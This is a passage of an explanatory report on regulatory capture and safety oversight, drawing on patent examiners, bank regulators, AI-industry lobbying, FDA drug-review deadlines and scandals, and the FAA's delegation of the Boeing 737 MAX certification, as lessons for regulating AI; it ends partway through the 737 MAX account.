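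The US Patent and Trademark Office is an exception. Its examiners decide whether an inventor gets a patent, a temporary right to stop others from using the invention. Supervisors have to approve these decisions but usually do so with little scrutiny. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. An examiner with about two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

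Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who judged them and the firms that filed them. They used public lists of patent practitioners to find out where examiners went after leaving the patent office. They compared each examiner's decisions on a firm that later hired her with her decisions on other firms, and adjusted for differences between the firms, so an examiner who was generous to everybody or a firm that always filed good applications would not skew the result. The office also allocates applications more or less at random within each narrow technical unit, so examiners could not pick out the best applications from a favoured firm.

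Patent examiners approved applications from firms that later hired them 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more often (about 8.5 to 12 percentage points). They also required fewer changes. Examination adds about 65 words to the shortest independent claim in a typical successful application, and these words usually narrow what the patent covers. When the firm later hired the examiner, examination added about 12 to 14 fewer words. Other inventors later cited these patents 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that examiners had lowered the standard for them.

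Tabakovic and Wollmann have good evidence that innocent motives do not fully explain this. An examiner might admire a firm's work, approve more of it and then take a job there. But the gap averaged 7.4 percentage points in years when private employers were adding few jobs and 16 points when they were adding many, and it is hard to see why admiration would follow the job market. Examiners who later left were also about 5 points more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they had presumably considered applying. They favoured firms near their old colleges too, while examiners who stayed at the office did not.

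This can happen without a secret deal, because an examiner may simply avoid annoying somebody she will soon ask for a job. The study is unusually strong evidence that the prospect of a job can affect official decisions. It provides less evidence about favours to the companies that owned the inventions, because nearly all the employers were law firms.

### When industry wants skilled regulators

Research on banking is more reassuring. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tracked people moving between American bank regulators and private employers. More people both joined and left the regulators when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, one might expect more departures when enforcement was lax. Lucca and colleagues think their results better fit "regulatory schooling", in which officials acquire knowledge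 in government that banks will pay for.

Chicago Booth Review's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014) explains that regulators who want to impress future employers have a reason to introduce sophisticated rules that only insiders understand. Such rules could improve supervision, or they could serve mainly to make former regulators valuable.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that in the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, measures of its risk fell and it did more to manage risk. The effect was largest when the recruit came from an agency that directly supervised financial risk. They found little evidence of lower fines or weaker enforcement in the two years before and after the hire. But they could count only enforcement that regulators had made public, so they would have missed cases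 where a supervisor quietly chose not to act on a problem.

The findings are compatible, since the same people seem to have been better than average at their jobs and biased in a small share of cases. Patents that departing examiners granted received about 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those their colleagues granted, except where a future or prospective employer was involved. The patent study deserves more weight on favours because Tabakovic and Wollmann could see each decision, whereas the banking researchers saw only career moves and published penalties. It is unclear whether banks receive similar favours in private.

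Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding that governments should ban officials from joining industry. A ban could deter talented people from public service and might remove a reason for officials to work hard. A narrower rule would take officials off cases involving firms with which they are discussing a job. This rule would not cover firms that officials only hope to join, but an agency could check for favoritism toward those firms by having a second examiner review a random sample of decisions.

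### Proving capture

Stigler's followers sometimes treated any rule that helped an industry as evidence of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter standard, under which anyone alleging capture must show both that the industry's efforts drew policy away from a defensible account of the public interest and that the industry intended this.

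The patent study meets much of this standard. The public presumably wants examiners to treat applicants alike, and the data show that they did not. The study does not prove intent by the law firms, which may have hired former examiners for their knowledge and received the leniency without asking for it. Tabakovic and Wollmann use a broader definition, which is better for finding bias because it counts a regulator as captured if she favours a firm because she wants to work there, whatever the firm intended. Carpenter and Moss's definition is better for deciding whether to blame the industry.

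Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced the agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public still gains from having it. Weak capture is therefore usually a reason to repair an agency, although people often use evidence of capture to argue for deregulation. Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, in which firms weaken the rules that bind them. Stigler had concentrated on firms that use rules against competitors, but an industry can gain just as well from having no effective rules.

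### Influence through a shared outlook

An official can serve an industry without expecting anything in return. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, look up to, or know socially. American financial regulators before the 2008 crisis often had the same education as bankers and moved in the same circles, and many sincerely believed that sophisticated markets could largely regulate themselves. Critics have made a similar complaint about Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident.

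Laffont and Tirole's remedies do little when an official agrees with the industry. She is not hiding anything, so a reward for disclosure gives her no reason to change. A ban on later employment in the industry would not change her beliefs if she never planned to leave.

Kwak's theory is difficult to test, since well-connected bankers may also have had the better arguments. Social influence probably matters most when the evidence is technical and inconclusive, since an official then has to rely on people she trusts. The best protection is to make sure she regularly hears from capable people outside the industry, which is hard in a field where most experts work for a few companies.

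### Capture in AI policy

AI is such a field. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of capture in American AI policy, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten were concerned about influence over academics, nine about companies' control of information, and seven about companies' status among policymakers, which is close to Kwak's argument. The interviewees mostly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. These are informed opinions, but 17 interviews cannot establish how much policy the companies changed.

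Lobbying has since become a large expense. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. The Meta and Google figures cover all their lobbying, including on advertising, privacy and competition law, so they overstate spending on AI. But American lobbying disclosures also leave out campaign donations and research grants. The totals are evidence that the companies care about policy, but they are a poor measure of influence.

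Transformer reports that few congressional staff have the technical background to assess AI proposals, so they rely on briefings that companies sponsor. By the time of the article, state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, and Congress was considering a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for frontier models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but also earns its revenue from selling chips. Its engineers may be right about an export rule, but a congressional aide has no easy way to check.

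Congress had more help with technology until it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a board with equal numbers from both parties. At the end it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money, which is less than the $48.5 million the four companies spent on lobbying in 2025. A technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, though Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it only "better than nothing". Privately funded fellowships also place technologists in congressional offices, but critics object that some have links to the technology industry. Paying overseers with industry money raises the same problem on a larger scale.

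### Would safety rules protect the largest laboratories?

People who worry about capture disagree about what captured AI policy would look like. Wei's interviewees mostly feared rules that were too weak. Others think strict safety rules would suit the largest companies, because smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

Much of this argument has concerned licensing, the kind of control over entry that Stigler expected powerful industries to seek. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, requirements for developers to register and report to the government, and ways of enforcing the standards, possibly including licences. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although the paper did not represent their employers' views.

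In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape any rules written specifically for their technology, because they gain a great deal from favourable wording, while the losses are spread thinly across everyone else. He would mostly leave AI to general law on fraud, negligence and contract, which courts can apply to any new product. General law is harder for one industry to influence. But courts normally act after someone has been harmed, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be catastrophic.

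Peltzman's later work partly supports the worry about smaller firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his view that the American banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, drove many small banks out of the market through high compliance costs. Similarly, a $10 million testing requirement for AI would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion project and 20 per cent to the cost of a $50 million one. But Peltzman argues that a rule can both improve safety and reduce competition, so showing that it helps large firms does not settle whether the government should adopt it.

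Supporters of frontier rules can reasonably answer that the rules would apply only to developers at the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with models trained using very large amounts of computing power. A developer who can pay for that can probably pay for safety tests too, and a small company building on someone else's model would fall outside the rules. But Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that better data and algorithms can produce leading performance with less computing. If a regulator responded by lowering the threshold, rules meant for a few very large companies would gradually reach smaller ones.

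Whether safety rules entrench large laboratories depends heavily on how the rules are designed. If the largest developers must report what they are building and admit outside testers, officials get information they would otherwise have to take from company briefings, and no one needs permission to compete. Requiring a licence to train a model gives the regulator more power to prevent harm, but it also gives established firms much more to gain from influencing the regulator (*G* in Laffont and Tirole's terms). A government that introduces licensing will therefore need stronger protection against capture than one that only asks for reports.

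## The US Food and Drug Administration and the pace of drug review

Some proposals for approving AI models before release follow the example of American drug licensing. No company can sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and a decision can be worth billions of dollars to the company. Some critics have long accused the FDA of being too slow, while others have accused it of being too lenient. Researchers can test both complaints unusually well because they can measure how long each review took and find out which drugs later proved dangerous.

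### Approval before sale

The burden of proof is on the company, which must show the FDA that its drug is safe and effective. After laboratory and animal tests, the company asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people. Phase 1 trials give it to a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy ones, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for common side effects and early signs that it works. Phase 3 trials involve hundreds or thousands of patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, with patients randomly assigned to each. The traditional standard, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, is generally at least two adequate and well-controlled trials.

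The company then sends the FDA its results, including individual patient records. A team of doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists reviews them. The statisticians rerun the company's analysis to see whether a good result depends on leaving out certain patients or choosing a convenient measure of success. Inspectors visit factories and trial sites. In difficult cases the FDA also consults a committee of outside experts, whose advice it can reject. If the FDA doesn't approve the application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the defects, and the company can try again.

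The FDA's own staff check the evidence instead of relying on the company's summary, which demands a high level of regulatory competence. But the company still designs and runs the trials, and trials are too small to find rare dangers. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including even one case. Some harm will therefore appear only after approval, however careful the reviewers are.

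### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

The FDA had much weaker powers in 1960. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling the drug.

That September the FDA gave one of its newest medical officers, Frances Kelsey, an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor and told the manufacturer, Merrell, that its application was incomplete. Merrell sent more material, which she also found inadequate. Each refusal restarted the 60 days, and the company complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients taking the drug, and she asked Merrell whether it was safe in pregnancy.

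Kelsey had no evidence at the time that thalidomide caused birth defects. Doctors in Germany and Australia made that connection late in 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had only about 17 known cases, most of them from samples that Merrell had given to more than 1,000 doctors for supposedly experimental use.

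Congress changed the law in October 1962 to require companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. The law also gave the FDA more control over trials and required researchers to get patients' consent, with some exceptions.

Kelsey deserves her fame, but the burden of proof mattered as much as her judgement. She could keep thalidomide off the market because the company's evidence was inadequate. If she had needed to prove harm, Americans could have been buying the drug for about a year before anyone had the proof. The old law relied on an official objecting in time, a weakness the new law removed.

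### A reputation to protect

Thalidomide made the FDA one of the most admired agencies in Washington. Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that this kind of reputation explains much of what the agency does. Officials try to be seen as competent and vigilant by doctors, scientists, patients, companies and members of Congress. Their reputation gives them power that no statute does. For example, companies will redesign a trial because a reviewer hinted at a problem, and politicians risk looking reckless if they overrule the FDA's scientists.

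Reputation also makes officials cautious. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, journalists can name the drug and interview the families, but nobody can identify the people a delayed drug would have saved, even if there were just as many. Withdrawing a drug is also embarrassing, since it suggests that the original approval was wrong. Carpenter sees a similar problem in the FDA's monitoring of drugs already on sale, because every danger it finds may count as a failure of its earlier review.

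The theory offers an alternative to some claims of regulatory capture. Large drug companies often get quicker approvals than small ones, which looks like favouritism. Carpenter showed in a 2004 article that this could happen without capture, for instance because reviewers know more about a company whose earlier drugs they have examined. A weakness of the theory is that it can explain almost any decision after the fact, since the FDA has several audiences who want different things. It is more useful for predicting which mistakes officials will fear most.

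### The charge of delay

Reviews became slower after the law changed in 1962. Harvard News Office (2008) reports that the FDA approved most drugs within a few months in the 1950s and added new steps after thalidomide and other failures. In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many drugs reached British patients first. People called this delay the "drug lag". Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 change, and he concluded that patients had lost more than they gained.

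Both arguments have problems. Introductions of new drugs also fell in Britain, though by less, so the American law cannot explain the whole decline. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that it could severely damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The delays may still have done harm, because other drugs of the same type turned out to be very valuable.

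AIDS made the harm of delay much easier to see. Patients who expected to die within a year or two had little reason to fear a side effect that might appear in ten. In October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's offices in Maryland, demanding earlier access to experimental drugs. They could speak for the people whom delay was killing, whereas victims of slow approval usually have no such advocates. That month the FDA wrote new rules for drugs treating life-threatening diseases.

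In 1992 the FDA created "accelerated approval", which lets it approve a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Congress dealt with ordinary delay through the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies pay fees when they apply for approval, and in return the FDA hires reviewers with the money and commits to deadlines. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) explains that the fees must add to the money Congress provides rather than replace it. Congress must renew the law every five years, and the FDA negotiates new targets with the industry before each renewal.

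*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes how the deadlines work. The FDA had six months from the date a company applied to review a "priority" drug, one that offers a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months to review a standard drug. In 1997 the standard deadline became 10 months. The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

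The FDA can meet its deadline by either approving or refusing a drug. Steven Grossman, a consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, says the fee "does not buy yes".

Reviews became much faster. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives an average of more than 29 months in 1992 and a median today of 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones. Comparing an average with a median probably exaggerates the improvement, since a few very long reviews pull an average up. The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the law, also reports that 70 per cent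 of new medicines were approved abroad first in 1992, whereas about 70 per cent are now approved first in the United States.

The effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from the effect of the money. Carpenter and colleagues report that the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and more reviewers would have shortened the queue even without deadlines.

Industry fees now provide close to half of the FDA's budget and roughly two-thirds of what it spends on human drugs. Like other overseers funded by industry, the FDA has reason to keep the companies that pay it satisfied. Each company pays whether or not its drug is approved, which limits the pressure on any single decision. The industry has more influence over general priorities, because it negotiates the targets. The fee program expires every five years, a form of planned adaptation that makes Congress review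 it regularly. But Congress has to renew the program in some form or the FDA will lose much of its staff, so lawmakers can't easily reject the arrangement altogether.

### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared new drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office that the deadline drugs were two to three times as likely to leave the market over safety concerns. They were also two to seven times as likely to receive a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on an FDA label.

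FDA officials disputed the result in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with more years of data. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For standard drugs the peak came at 12 months and moved to 10 when Congress changed the deadline, which is strong evidence that the deadlines caused the peaks.

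They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006. The ranges in the table are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Later event | Odds for deadline drugs compared with others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

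If two in 100 other drugs were withdrawn, odds 6.9 times as high would mean that about 12 in 100 deadline drugs were withdrawn. But the range for withdrawals is very wide because withdrawals are rare, so the study gives only a vague idea of the effect's size. The result for dosage forms could easily be due to chance.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when officials settle the warnings on the label. In 2003 government inspectors reported that FDA staff had complained of rushing to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. An official who misses a deadline is certain to be noticed, but the consequences of a hastily written warning may take years to appear, if ever.

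Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result, and that its data contained clear errors. After correcting both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time constraints and safety problems. Lanthier and Nardinelli had been among the FDA officials who objected in 2008.

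One possible confounder is difficulty. Reviewers may settle easy cases early and argue about risky drugs until the deadline, so drugs approved just before it would have more problems even if nobody rushed. But the most difficult drugs should often miss the deadline, and Carpenter and colleagues counted those in the comparison group.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, used a different method and found some support for the rushing explanation. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. About 20 per cent of approvals come in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). These results are harder to explain by the difficulty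 of the cases, because a drug's risks do not depend on the time of year, although officials might still leave certain kinds of cases until the end of the year. The results also suggest that abolishing the legal deadlines would not stop officials from rushing.

Rushing probably does some harm, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The 1992 law may still have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than 56,000 years, even if the law was to blame for every death from drugs later withdrawn for safety. Those figures depend on generous assumptions about how much new drugs help, but the gap is large. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that the deadlines may have done good overall, but they quote an AIDS activist who came to regret the campaign for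 speed because it had put toxic drugs on the market without good evidence that they worked.

### OxyContin and Aduhelm

The FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in December 1995. According to the label, the drug's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce" its potential for abuse. The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, had run no trial to test this claim, but its sales staff used it to reassure doctors. People soon learned to crush the tablets to get the whole dose at once.

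The FDA removed the sentence in 2001 and added a boxed warning. Two years later the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that abusers may have learned how to defeat the slow release from another part of the label, which warned patients not to crush the tablets. In 2007 Purdue's parent company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug by claiming that it was less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers.

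Curtis Wright, the FDA medical officer who led the review, left the agency in 1997 and was working for Purdue by 1998. A 2006 internal memo by federal prosecutors described Purdue employees helping him write parts of his review in a hotel room near his office. Prosecutors did not charge Wright, and his later job does not prove that he favoured Purdue during the review. The patent research gives good reason to worry about such cases, but it cannot show whether he did.

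The way the FDA reviewed OxyContin contributed to the failure, as did one official's conduct. The agency asked mainly whether the drug helped patients who took it as directed, and paid much less attention to people who would misuse it. In 2017 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that the FDA weigh the wider effects of opioids, including misuse, when it reviews them.

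Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm raised doubts before it reached the market. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. It later analysed additional data and reported that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, though not in the other. An FDA statistician thought the evidence insufficient. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted that the favourable trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain.

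The FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in June 2021, against the advice of its outside advisers. It granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help them. The advisers had not considered that route, and three of them resigned over the decision. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year.

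Staff of two committees in the House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and described the approval process as "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, and found that officials had not kept proper records of others. The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing paper for the advisers that gave too little space to the disagreement inside the agency. The FDA replied that it needed to work closely with companies to develop treatments for serious diseases. It often does, but that is a poor reason to let a company help write the document the advisers will use to judge its drug.

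The response to Aduhelm's approval supports Carpenter's view of reputation. Several leading hospitals refused to give patients the drug, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. FDA approval had usually been enough to secure both hospital use and Medicare coverage. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

Aduhelm was an unusual case, but the risk of acting on early evidence is common. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, typically after about two years. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show that faster approval caused the problems. The actions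 may also reflect the FDA learning from experience, as a regulator should when it approves drugs early.

### Losing reviewers and promising speed

The FDA has lost many of its experienced staff since President Trump returned to office. Layoffs, buyouts, retirements and resignations have removed about 20 per cent of its employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). The health department puts the fall at 4,550 employees by April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's FDA Pick Heidi Overton Collapses Before Senate Vote*. Gingery (2026), in *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*, reports that the FDA says a fifth of its review staff left in 2025. The agency has been trying to hire replacements but still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open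 jobs*.

The FDA's output has held up surprisingly well. It approved 56 novel drugs in 2025, compared with 59 the year before, according to BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026). According to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026), the agency made 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier, but its novel approvals rose from 19 to 26. Grossman warns in the same article that approvals lag behind the agency's condition because they depend on work done months before. Approval counts are also a poor measure of the quality of review. If overstretched reviewers are missing dangers, the evidence will probably take years to appear.

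In 2025, while the agency was losing staff, its commissioner, Marty Makary, announced national priority vouchers, which promised much faster decisions, within one or two months, for drugs that served "national priorities". The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* reports that FDA staff feared the scheme was moving decisions from career scientists to political leaders. The drug centre's director, George Tidmarsh, declined to sign approvals under the scheme. Sara Brenner, Makary's principal deputy, also declined after looking into the legal questions, and the task passed to the deputy chief medical officer.

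The White House repeatedly announced vouchers alongside agreements in which drug companies cut their prices. Cheaper drugs are a legitimate aim, but a company's willingness to lower its prices is not evidence that its drug works. Using quick reviews as a bargaining tool invites political interference, even if every drug approved so far deserved approval. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that by November 2026 the FDA appeared to have quietly paused the scheme.

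Makary had resigned in May. On 17 November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him, Heidi Overton, a Trump policy adviser. Senators of both parties had questioned her about her independence from the president. In *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA*, Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, told Lupkin (2026) that the agency's condition mattered more than who led it, and that staff cuts, vacancies and political interference had damaged it. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that Brenner would take over temporarily. Some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term.

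The fee law is also due for renewal. It expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA must send Congress its proposals by 15 January, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The draft agreement would run until 2032 and includes an independent assessment of how the FDA handles first reviews. Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a new power to extend a deadline once when a company responds to problems that inspectors found at its factory.

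That extension would give reviewers more time in some cases where they might otherwise rush, but it covers only manufacturing problems. A similar extension for unresolved questions about safety or labelling would more directly address the risk that Carpenter and colleagues identified. The FDA will also need to replace the reviewers it has lost, because a deadline that gave a full team enough time may be too short for one that is a fifth smaller.

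## The Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough for American airlines to fly, but it leaves most of the checking to the manufacturers' employees. At the FDA, the agency's own scientists check the evidence that a drug company submits. Air travel became much safer under the FAA's arrangement, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed regulating AI in a similar way. But in 2018 and 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, software that most FAA officials had not understood repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

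### Why manufacturers' employees act for the FAA

An airliner contains far more engineering than a public agency can examine for itself. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. The people who designed a part also tend to understand it best. American law therefore lets the FAA authorise people outside the agency to run tests and approve designs on its behalf, a practice known as delegation. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do it too.

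The most detailed account of how delegation worked on the MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, often in an angry tone, but based it largely on Boeing's own emails and documents.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to represent it, some company employees and others independent consultants. In 2005 it introduced the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole company to run a unit of its own employees, whom it pays, to represent the FAA. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. By late 2011 the Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, was warning that the scheme had greatly reduced the FAA's say in who did the work.

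In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. On the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. About 45 FAA staff, 24 of them engineers, oversaw some 1,500 Boeing representatives. These shares are a crude measure of risk, because a cabin fitting counts as much as a flight control. More worryingly, the tasks the FAA first kept and later delegated included safety documents about the software involved in the crashes.

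### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. The company updated the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. When a manufacturer modifies an existing model, the FAA looks mainly at the parts that have changed, which saves a great deal of time and money. Pilots who already fly the older model may also need little new training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator, and Southwest had firm orders for 200.

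The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

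Whether this was acceptable depended on how Boeing classified a failure of the software. Manufacturers classify possible failures by how much harm they would cause, and more harmful failures must be rarer.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
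| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

Boeing originally classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure. A fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies about a million hours in total, so the standard for that class would allow about ten such failures a year. That would be reasonable if pilots could always correct them. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on a single sensor.

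The classification therefore rested on how fast pilots would react. FAA guidance assumes they will respond to this kind of problem within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". The House committee found at least six internal Boeing documents from between 2015 and 2018 that mentioned the test, but no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test. Boeing responded that no rule had required it to share the documents.

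In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed with the plan. Another asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off.

The early version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and it could do so again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed. The MAX's chief project engineer, who approved the change, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS used only one sensor,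 that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had been slow to react to it.

Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

### The first crash and the decision to keep flying

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. An off-duty pilot in a spare seat told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power, the step that had saved the aircraft. The next day, another crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

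Lion Air's maintenance and record-keeping contributed to the crash. But sensors do fail, and most pilots had never heard of MCAS. Even the advisories Boeing and the FAA issued to pilots in the days after the crash did not name it. The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from its draft.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding them.

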